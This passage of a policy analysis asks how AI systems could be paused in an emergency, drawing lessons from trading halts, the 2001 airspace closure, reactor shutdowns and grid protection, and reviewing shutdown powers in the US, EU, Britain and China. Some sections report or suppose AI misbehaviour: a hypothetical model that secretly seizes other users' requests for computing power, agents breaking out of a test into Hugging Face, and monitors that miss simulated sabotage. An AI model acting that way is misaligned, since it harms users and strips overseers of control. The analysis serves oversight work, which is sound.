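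U.S. controllers could also send aircraft to another country. *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (AIN, 2001) reports that 120 flights from overseas diverted to Canada and the rest turned back. Canada had to land these flights along with its own traffic while closing its own airspace. A country that paused AI and expected its hospitals to use foreign providers would need similar help, which would be unavailable if the other country paused at the same time.

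The command centre allowed medical, military and police flights during the shutdown. AIN (2007) reports that the centre gave each one a separate radar code, based on details including the reason for the flight and the names of everyone on board. Anthropic had no comparable way to tell its users apart in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from everyone.

FAA staff improvised the stop in a few hours, but getting back to normal took much longer. Flights resumed two days later, "a little at a time", as the director of air traffic control put it in a memo that Dwyre quotes. Kraus, in *Looking Back on 9/11*, describes FAA staff working 14 to 16 hours a day over the following weeks, partly on plans to reopen the airspace.

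### A reactor stays hot after it stops

In an emergency, control rods drop into a nuclear reactor and absorb neutrons, which ends the chain reaction within seconds. The used fuel goes on producing heat, though, because it contains radioactive material that continues to decay. Engineers can estimate this heat, as a share of the reactor's full power, with a standard approximation:

0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

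Here t is the number of seconds since the shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor ran before it. Suppose a reactor has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year.

| Time since shutdown | Heat still produced |
|---|---|
| 1 second | About 190 MW |
| 1 hour | About 32 MW |
| 1 day | About 14 MW |
| 1 week | About 8 MW |

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it long afterward. On 11 March 2011, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically after an earthquake, as designed. But the earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The cooling failed, and fuel melted in all three reactors.

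Stopping an AI agent can also leave urgent work behind. Suppose a pause stops an agent halfway through moving 2,000 hospital appointments to a new calendar. Some patients may have two appointments and others none, so staff have to find the errors and finish the job. Nuclear engineers can calculate in advance how much heat they will have to remove after a shutdown, but hospital staff can find out what work remains only if the program running the agent recorded each step somewhere they can still read it.

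### Comparing the halts on five points

| Halt | Did one rule bind everyone? | Was the trigger known in advance? | How long did it last? | Did linked activities stop together? | Was the restart defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures, May 2010 | No, it applied to one exchange | Yes | 5 seconds | No, shares kept trading | Yes |
| US single securities, August 2015 | Yes for stopping, no for reopening | Yes | At least 5 minutes each time | Partly: a fund's options stopped with it, but the shares it held often didn't | Only in part, and exchanges differed |
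| Chinese shares, January 2016 | Yes | Yes | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Yes, across the share market | Yes |
| US market, March 2020 | Yes | Yes | 15 minutes | Almost: futures stopped a minute later | Yes |
| US civil flights, September 2001 | Yes, with exceptions | No | About two days before flights began to resume | Yes, and Canada followed | No |
| Reactor shutdown | It applies to one plant | Yes | Hours to months | No, because cooling has to continue | Yes |

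China's breaker did well on nearly all five points and still failed, because its two triggers were badly chosen. The 2001 grounding had no preset trigger or defined restart, yet it went smoothly because experienced people already controlled the whole system. Clear rules are evidently not enough, and skilled people can make up for the lack of some rules. AI companies have no equivalent of the FAA's command centre, so they would probably depend more on rules agreed beforehand.

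The argument for one common rule applies fairly well to AI, since the NYSE's attempt to slow trading on its own sent orders to venues less able to handle them. But such a rule would be harder to enforce for AI, because no government can reach every copy of an open-weight model the way the FAA could ground every civil aircraft in American airspace. The trading problems of August 2015 also suggest that AI providers should agree in advance on how to restart after a pause.

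The stock market's short, fixed halts carry over much less well to AI. Fifteen minutes is often long enough for buyers to study prices and return, but engineers may need days to understand why a model is dangerous. Shareholders still own their shares during a halt, and most can wait to sell them, but a hospital can't delay intensive care until a paused AI system is running again.

The exceptions of 2001 are an imperfect guide for hospitals. An air ambulance was a separate aircraft, so letting it fly didn't put a hijacker back in the air, but a hospital exempt from an AI pause would still be using the suspect model. That could be acceptable if the danger came from particular users, or from tools the hospital doesn't need. If the model itself might act against its users, the hospital would need a fallback instead of an exemption.

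## In what order and at what speed should AI systems be paused?

An emergency pause of AI needs a plan for which services stop first, how long each has to shut down, and what happens if a step fails. When the FAA cleared US airspace in 2001, for example, it stopped departures before it ordered aircraft to land. Power engineers solve a similar problem through protection coordination, which means setting relays so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others act only if it fails.

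### Three relays in a row

On a power line from a substation to a village, relay A might be at the substation, B halfway along and C near the village. If a tree falls on the line beyond C, the short circuit draws a large current through all three relays, which detect it at the same instant. If they acted together, everyone along the line would lose power and the repair crew wouldn't know where to look, so engineers give each relay a different delay.

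| Relay | Delay | What it does about a fault beyond C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 seconds | Opens its breaker, so only the village loses power |
| B | 0.6 seconds | Resets once the current stops, and opens only if C has failed |
| A | 0.9 seconds | Opens only if both B and C have failed |

B starts timing when it detects the fault, without waiting for a message that C has failed, so a failure at C adds a 0.3-second delay and makes the outage somewhat wider.

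The time gap between two relays has to cover everything that could make them act in the wrong order. In an example from the *Distribution Automation Handbook* by ABB, which makes electrical equipment, the gap is 150 milliseconds: 50 for timing errors in the two relays, 50 for the breaker to open, 30 for the last moments when a relay can no longer cancel its command to open the breaker, and 20 as a safety margin. Another type of relay needs 360 milliseconds in ABB's example, because errors in measuring the current also affect its timing. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, gives 200 to 500 milliseconds as typical.

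The delays have a cost. A fault between A and B is closest to the substation and draws the most current, yet A takes 0.9 seconds to clear it. The most violent fault lasts longest. Engineers can reduce this problem with inverse-time relays, which act sooner when the current is higher. For a common type, ABB gives the delay in seconds as

k × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the current, the relay starts timing when the current reaches Is, and k is a setting. If k is 0.2, the relay takes about 2 seconds at twice Is, 1 second at four times Is and 0.6 seconds at ten times Is.

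Distance relays, which are common on long lines, use voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is. Zone 1 covers the first 80% to 90% of the line and has no added delay, according to GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays*. It stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 reaches past the far end, typically to 120–150% of the line's length. Its delay is usually 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, according to ManualsLib's *Application of Settings*, a chapter from a relay manual. Zone 3 is a backup for relays elsewhere, so it has a longer delay and often reaches twice the line's length or more. That long reach can make it respond to disturbances it isn't meant to handle, and Zone 3 relays spread the 2003 blackout.

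People can also stop an AI service at several points. Suppose a travel company's AI agent starts issuing refunds to fraudsters. The company has five minutes to revoke the agent's passwords. If the refunds continue, the AI provider blocks the company's access at 15 minutes, and the provider's other customers notice nothing. But the provider sees only the requests to its model, not the refunds, so it can't start timing on its own as relay B does. The travel company's software would have to alert the provider as soon as the trouble began, rather than after the company had failed to stop the agent.

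The order changes if the fault is in the model. The provider is then nearest to the fault, and asking thousands of companies to switch off their applications first would waste hours. A pause plan therefore needs at least two sequences, and whoever runs it has to work out early where the fault is.

Correct relay settings also go out of date. Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, engineers at a Californian water utility and a relay manufacturer, cite a NERC finding that incorrect relay settings are a leading factor in unwanted disconnections. NERC now has a standard that requires companies to keep their relays operating in the intended order, but many utilities lack mature processes for meeting it.

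### Disconnecting customers in steps

Relays isolate a fault, whereas load shedding deals with a shortage of power by disconnecting demand in steps as the grid's frequency falls. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires grid operators in continental Europe to disconnect the first 5% of national demand at 49 Hz and a total of 45% by 48 Hz. They must use at least six steps, none larger than 10%. They could, for example, disconnect 5% at 49 Hz and another 8% at every further drop of 0.2 Hz.

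NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* sets these steps for larger companies in the north-east of the main eastern grid, where the normal frequency is 60 Hz:

| Stage | Frequency | Time to act | Share of the company's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.3 seconds | About 7% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.3 seconds | About 7% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.3 seconds | About 7% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.3 seconds | About 7% |
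| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 seconds | 2–3% |

The second stage happens only if disconnecting the first 7% of demand doesn't restore frequency, so nobody has to calculate the size of the shortage in advance. If frequency stops falling but stays too low, the fifth stage disconnects a little more demand after ten seconds. The smallest companies in the scheme disconnect 28% to 50% in a single step, presumably because they have too few lines to divide. Small AI providers may likewise be unable to divide a pause into small stages.

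The European rules start with milder measures. Where time allows, generators raise their output, and charging batteries start to supply power or disconnect before any customer loses supply. But once a step in disconnecting customers is due, the European Commission tells grid companies not to deliberately delay it. Grid companies must also avoid cutting off generators along with the customers, since that would deepen the shortage. The equivalent mistake during an AI pause would be to cut off the engineers repairing the model or the people defending networks against it.

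Providers can copy this method in a pause when the danger is measurable. If criminals are using a model for fraud, the provider can block new accounts, count the fraud attempts and restrict more users only if the count stays high. If the danger is a hidden flaw, nobody could tell from the outside whether the last step had been enough, so the steps would have to follow a fixed schedule until the model is off.

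### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Load shedding works partly because the thresholds differ, but a great many solar installations in Germany had the same one. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on local networks to switch off immediately if frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This made sense for any single installation, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power. Döring, a consultant at the energy firm Ecofys, recalls that solar power played a negligible role at the time. By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, around 70% of it on local networks.

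If all those panels switched off together, the surplus would become a severe shortage. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* says about 9 GW could disappear at once on a sunny day, while the European grid kept reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. Döring puts the worst case at 14 GW. Frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the disturbance of November 2006, but that was after ten at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

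New installations had better settings from 2011, at first voluntarily. Existing ones needed a law, the Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), which is the federal government's ordinance on grid stability. It gave technicians a sequence of options for the inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid:

1. If possible, they set the inverter to reduce its output gradually as frequency rises.
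2. If it could only switch on or off, they gave it one of sixteen cut-off values between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. The grid operators had to spread these values evenly by generating capacity.
3. If even that would have meant replacing the inverter, they left it alone.

If 9 GW were spread evenly over sixteen values, it would disconnect in blocks of about 560 MW, each less than a fifth of the reserve. Inverters in the second group also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that they didn't switch on and off repeatedly.

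Changing one number in each inverter was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a forum of German grid engineers, counted about 315,000 installations and estimated that technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote adjustment was often possible only for systems far larger than 100 kilowatts. At 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month, the work would take about three years. The estimated cost was 65 to 175 million euros. Döring later put the number of installations at around 400,000. The ordinance covered only systems above 10 kilowatts, with deadlines from August 2013 for the largest to December 2014 for the smallest.

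pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that some 90,000 medium-sized systems were due to be retrofitted by May 2014, but that the number of network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers involved had caused delays. By then the government was also dealing with the opposite problem. Wind, biomass and other plants totalling 27 GW would switch off if frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, and owners had to change the settings on about 21,000 of them. Gradual reduction has been compulsory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

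A pause order that takes effect for every customer at noon would disconnect them all at once, which was also the defect of the single 50.2 Hz cut-off for solar systems. Providers could instead stagger the pause so that about the same amount of work stops at each step, since one large bank may send more work than a thousand small shops. A provider can change its own schedule centrally, which is much easier than visiting 315,000 roofs. But it can't change how its customers' software reacts when the model becomes unavailable. Companies are writing that software now, and including an agreed range of waiting times from the start would take almost no extra work.

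### Five ways to restrict a model

An AI provider has finer controls than a circuit breaker, which can only open or close. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these controls into five categories. The paper predates today's agents, but its categories still cover most of what a provider can do.

| Family | Examples | A danger it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people, or admit only those on an approved list | Known attackers |
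| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour or the number of applications | Misuse that depends on volume |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle, restrict its autonomy | Dangerous biological designs |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, remove tools such as web browsing | Agents that could do damage elsewhere |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy the copies | A model that is dangerous in itself |

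Providers can combine these measures, but only for models they still control, which excludes downloaded open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest starting mild measures on weak evidence and severe ones only on strong evidence, which limits the damage from false alarms.

An allowlist lets safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, keep access when others lose it. It has to exist before the emergency. In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people use the extra capacity to run agents that attack a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except the safety-critical customers already on its list, and it calls or writes to critical customers who aren't on the list to discuss a substitute. The US order of June 2026 was meant to limit users but in practice became a shutdown.

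Some limits can apply automatically, but what they measure matters a great deal. In another invented case, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power. About 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the question, rising to about 30% an hour later. The provider's software restricts access when users mark 3% of all answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go straight into other programs. Even if they marked every bad answer they saw, the limit would take effect only once about 30% of answers were bad.

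O'Brien and colleagues mention two early withdrawals that were easy. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anything depended on either system, but gentler options than shutdown matter more once a model is part of many other products.

### A staged pause, worked through

In the earlier example, one provider handles 40 of every 100 units of AI work, and the others have room for 15 more. If researchers found a flaw that would let outsiders take over that provider's agents, and as far as anyone knew nobody had used it yet, the provider could stage the pause as follows. The classes and times are illustrative, and a real plan would need figures from the customers.

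| Class of use | Units | When access ends | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents that act without approval | 5 | Within 15 minutes, once they have recorded their last step | The work waits, or people take over |
| 2. Private chat, and jobs that can wait | 15 | During the first hour | The work waits |
| 3. Office and programming tools | 12 | Between the first and third hours | Another provider, as far as there is room |
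| 4. Urgent services such as fraud checks | 6 | By the fourth hour | Reserved capacity at another provider |
| 5. Services whose interruption could kill | 2 | Within 24 hours, with no tools in the meantime | Reserved capacity, with extra staff on duty |

The agents stop first because the flaw is most dangerous in them. The other classes then stop in order of how well they can operate without the model, starting with those that manage best.

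Spare capacity has to be assigned in the opposite order. If the people in class 2 lose access first and move to other providers, their 15 units fill all the available room before any fraud checks have moved. So before anyone loses access, the provider first has its competitors reserve 8 units for classes 4 and 5. That leaves 7 units for the 12 in class 3. The other 5 units in class 3 go unserved, along with the 20 in classes 1 and 2. Staging doesn't reduce this total of 25 units, but it puts the shortage where it does the least harm.

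Within class 3, the provider forms twelve groups of one unit each and cuts off one group every ten minutes. Each cutoff adds load to the other providers equal to at most about 1.3% of their total capacity. Meanwhile, the provider gradually lowers the power use of its idle chips to protect the grid.

A customer in class 4 or 5 confirms its fallback by sending real work through it and having somebody check the answers. A reply that says "ready" wouldn't reveal a silent failure. The plan then needs rules for moving between steps:

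- **Continue** when the time for the next group arrives and the previous groups' fallbacks are working.
- **Hold** for up to 30 minutes if other providers start refusing reserved work, or if the grid operator asks for a slower reduction.
- **Skip ahead** if anyone finds the flaw in use. Classes 1 to 4 then stop at once, and class 5 gets only the minutes it needs to switch.

In classes 1 to 4, the cut-off goes ahead at the deadline even if the customer has not confirmed, so that a customer who never confirms cannot block the plan. In class 5, the provider telephones, and if necessary a named official decides. The 30-minute limit on holding also keeps the plan from being blocked, since on a busy day someone could find a new excuse to wait every half hour.

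### When notice is worth the danger

Whether customers should get any notice depends on two quantities: how much harm the notice avoids, and how much harm the model may do in the meantime. Suppose cutting off a service at once would cause 100 units of harm, and four hours' notice would lower that to 10. The notice saves 90 units over four hours, or 22.5 an hour. It pays only while running the service adds less than 22.5 units of expected harm an hour. In general, with n hours of notice, the limit is

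(harm of an immediate cut-off − harm of a cut-off with notice) / n

Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, so a small chance of a very large disaster is enough to justify an immediate stop. If a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, giving four hours' notice is worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster is below 0.225% an hour.

The calculation compares four hours with none, and something in between may be better than either. Suppose the first hour of notice does the most good, and running the service adds 20 units of expected harm an hour:

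| Notice | Harm from the cut-off | Harm from running on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 hours | 28 | 40 | 68 |
| 3 hours | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Four hours' notice passes the test because 20 is less than 22.5, but two hours' notice is better. The notice period should end when another hour would add more risk of harm than it would prevent.

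Pausing in stages helps most when the danger grows with use. If all 40 units of work together add 200 units of expected harm an hour, four hours is too long to wait before stopping all of it. But class 5 has only 2 of the 40 units and would add about 10 units of harm an hour, so if its figures for notice are the same 100 and 10, it can safely have its four hours. This reasoning fails if the model can do its full harm through one open connection, because keeping 5% of the service running would then keep nearly all of the danger.

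Nobody will know these numbers accurately in an emergency, but people can estimate the harm of a cut-off beforehand by switching a service to its fallback and recording what goes wrong. Good fallbacks also let the provider act sooner, because well-prepared customers need less notice. If fallbacks reduce the harm of an immediate cut-off from 100 units to 30, and notice still lowers it to 10, the limit falls to 5 units an hour.

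### Breakers for accidents and escalation for adversaries

The staged pause above assumes that nothing is working against it. Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and adversaries need different responses. An accident among interacting agents stops when somebody breaks the connection between them, so he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up beforehand and can quickly reset. For an adversarial AI, which adapts to whatever people do, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Each requires higher authorisation than the last and stays in place until somebody has verified that the system is no longer a threat.

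He gives examples for each of his three classes of response:

| Class | Breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Shutting down networks, denying it computing power |
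| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher considers breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. He thinks companies and governments could install them for the lower classes now with little political difficulty, since stock markets, reactors and power grids already have similar devices. Escalation would need legal authority at the level of national security.

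Agents that flood a network by accident may look much like agents doing it on purpose, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection. He also describes the distinction between breakers and escalation as underdeveloped. If responders guess wrong, a breaker that resets itself after 15 minutes would give an adversary a second chance, while a slow chain of authorisations could let a simple accident run for hours. One compromise is to make the stop automatic but leave the reset to people, who can investigate whether it was an accident or an attack while the system is off.

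His rule for moving up a class could also mean waiting too long. He proposes that the damage from an incident should first reach roughly the damage that the next class of containment would itself cause, which keeps the response in proportion. But suppose an incident has done 5 units of harm and will probably do 1,000 more, and stopping it would do 100. Waiting for the first 100 units of damage would gain nothing. The decision should compare the harm from stopping with the harm that stopping would still prevent, as in the calculation for notice.

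### Objections to exemptions and notice

Exempting some customers from a pause can leave the danger in place. In a third case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a stronger one. The company considers preserving access for customers on its allowlist, then cuts them off too, because the attackers could break into their accounts. In the case of the model that took over other users' requests, the exempt customers keep receiving irrelevant answers after everyone else has lost access. Their requests help the security team see that something is interfering with the service, but the team doesn't reach that conclusion and shut the model down until five in the morning.

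Exemptions from a pause work best when they cover a task rather than a customer. A hospital might keep the model for summarising notes, with no tools, no internet connection and a nurse who reads each summary. The provider can also cap the exempt class, as grid companies do with each step of load shedding, so that it doesn't grow whenever an important customer complains. As with any exemption, these limits aren't enough if the model itself works against its users.

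Giving notice may also warn an adversary, whether a person or an AI, that a stop is coming. If the provider has reason to suspect an adversary, it should give no notice and accept the greater disruption of a sudden cut-off. The most critical services therefore need fallbacks that work within minutes, even if the usual plan gives them a day.

A plan with five classes can also fail in more ways than a single switch, especially at night. Utilities have trouble keeping relay settings correct, which suggests that this objection is serious. Grid companies in north-eastern North America must report every year how much demand each load-shedding stage would remove, and an AI provider could check its customer classes the same way. It should also keep the single switch in case the staged plan fails.

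Gruetzemacher would have an AI system disconnect by default if someone tampers with its breaker or the breaker fails. That is right for an agent that trades shares or writes code. But for a service that helps keep patients alive, disconnection is safe only if the fallback starts automatically.

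## Who could order a pause, and how would companies and governments act together?

An AI company can stop its own models whenever it likes, but stopping several companies' models together is much harder. Governments' powers mostly apply to one company at a time, and the shutdown procedures AI companies have described cover only their own systems.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

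The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop the evaluation if the alert had counted as severe, because it was not a false alarm.

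Thirty minutes is a long time for software. During the break-in, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision. It is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI wrote the rule in response to an incident in its own research systems, where a false alarm interrupts an experiment. A false alarm about a model inside hospital software would do much more harm. Half an hour might be enough to identify a false alarm, but not to warn thousands of customers, and OpenAI's account includes no procedure for moving them to another model.

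Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage, according to Axios. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, its monitors missed the same 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A rule that takes effect only after an alarm can't help when the monitors miss an attack. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells customers a switch that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the agent's credentials. That could contain a faulty agent, but the model behind it would keep serving everyone else.

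### The export-control letter

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the US Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without a public rule or a comment period.

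They also need little agreement within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review and didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the bureau had relied on the government's own assessment of the models' risks. A process this quick is useful in an emergency, but nobody outside the department had to check the evidence before it sent the letter.

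The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

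Using a model also probably doesn't count as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

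The government could reasonably reply that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the export rules already exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might themselves be controlled information. But he wrote before the letter became public, and the letter refers to the models rather than to particular answers.

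An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor basis for an emergency pause. It restricts only foreigners' access, so a provider that had verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. If the danger comes from the model itself, much of that danger would remain.

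### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a power made for the purpose. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would hold it, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of its session. The main provisions in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are these:

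| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those developed with computing power that would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Required abilities | Stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down |
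| Incidents that allow an order | Interference with a lawful shutdown; concealment from monitoring; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; loss of control |
| Reporting | Within 15 days after the company learns of an incident |
| After an order | The company preserves the weights and records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied |
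| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| Appeal | To DHS within 48 hours, with a decision within five days; to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order |

The bill's list of incidents is broad. It defines loss of control to include any case, outside testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if no harm follows. An office agent that quietly changed its own safety settings could qualify. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, which no event has met so far.

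But DHS could act only after determining that an incident had occurred. If researchers found a dangerous flaw that nobody had yet exploited, the emergency power would not apply. This would rule out many cases in which there is still time to give notice and pause in stages.

Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal, though it might have applied to neither. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the model was still unreleased. The June order concerned a way to bypass safeguards, and the government hadn't publicly linked it to any of the harms on the list.

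### What the bill leaves to later rules

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to write rules on shutdown capability. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version, and the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill therefore covers the danger of a cascade, but DHS could consider that danger and then require nothing to reduce it. The bill requires no drills, and the standards DHS would publish for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary.

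Any action DHS ordered would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That test doesn't include the harm from stopping the model, so an official could meet it by considering only the model's danger.

California's legislature had tried a different approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and, when doing so, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This gave the developer the duty to consider disruption at the time of the shutdown, whereas Lieu and Moran gave it to DHS months or years before. SB 1047's approach has the advantage of using current facts. But a developer that doesn't know which of its customers are hospitals can't assess much of the risk at that point, so a workable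 law would need both duties.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for choosing models by cost and size, which he said could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. The federal bill has the same weakness, though DHS would have to update its definitions every year and consider what the models can do.

The fine might not deter the largest companies. A penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model could ignore the order, pay the fine and still make money. But the government could also go to court, and few companies would want to be seen running a model that officials had declared out of control.

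A mistaken order could last a week or more, because it stays in force while DHS considers the company's petition. The company has up to 48 hours to file the petition, and DHS then has five days to decide. If DHS doesn't respond in that time, the petition is denied. Only the company can petition, so a hospital that lost the service would have no formal way to object.

Each order would go to the company whose system was involved in the incident. For a coordinated pause, DHS would have to find a separate incident at each company. It would have no power under the emergency provisions to make unaffected providers reserve capacity for hospitals or turn away less urgent work.

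### The European Union, Britain and China

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching new customers, and a recall as returning it or disabling what customers already have. An emergency pause would therefore have to be closer to a recall.

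These powers suit a product regulator, who normally has time to evaluate a model and negotiate. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. National authorities that find a dangerous AI application can give its operator up to 15 working days to correct or remove it. They can set a shorter deadline, but the Act contains no ready-made procedure for stopping a model within the hour. The power also covers only the EU market. If a model were attacking computers over the internet, removing it from Europe would do little to protect Europeans.

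Britain has been considering new powers in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net". A data centre shutdown is simple to order, but it would also stop everything else running there, and cutting the power suddenly could disturb the grid.

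According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the government's own amendments would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's products. The government wouldn't have to send the supplier a copy of the order, and could keep the supplier's name secret. A minister could use this power against a foreign AI provider that ignored British orders. But secrecy would make a pause more dangerous, because the supplier couldn't help its customers switch and other providers wouldn't know to expect them.

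On 19 October the government proposed another clause to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI occur and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world after very little parliamentary scrutiny. She also argues that British companies depend on American and Chinese models, so rules that delay access to those models would weaken Britain's cyber defences.

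Chinese regulators have broad powers, though these weren't written with runaway models in mind. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it commits serious violations or refuses to correct a problem. This power fits a pause fairly well. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can temporarily restrict network communications in an area during a major public security emergency, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Doing so would also cut off many services unrelated to AI, including some that people would need as fallbacks.

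### The case for and against a government switch

Supporters of the American bill argue that companies currently have no legal duty to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. Lieu says the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June because it had nothing better. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question was about whether companies should be able to stop their systems, which is less controversial than whether a minister should be able to force them to.

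Much of the criticism of the June order was about how officials used their power. CEPA notes that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet Washington disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, calls export control the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument" and asks who may use such a switch, and on what evidence. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a defined process. Days before he received the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism.

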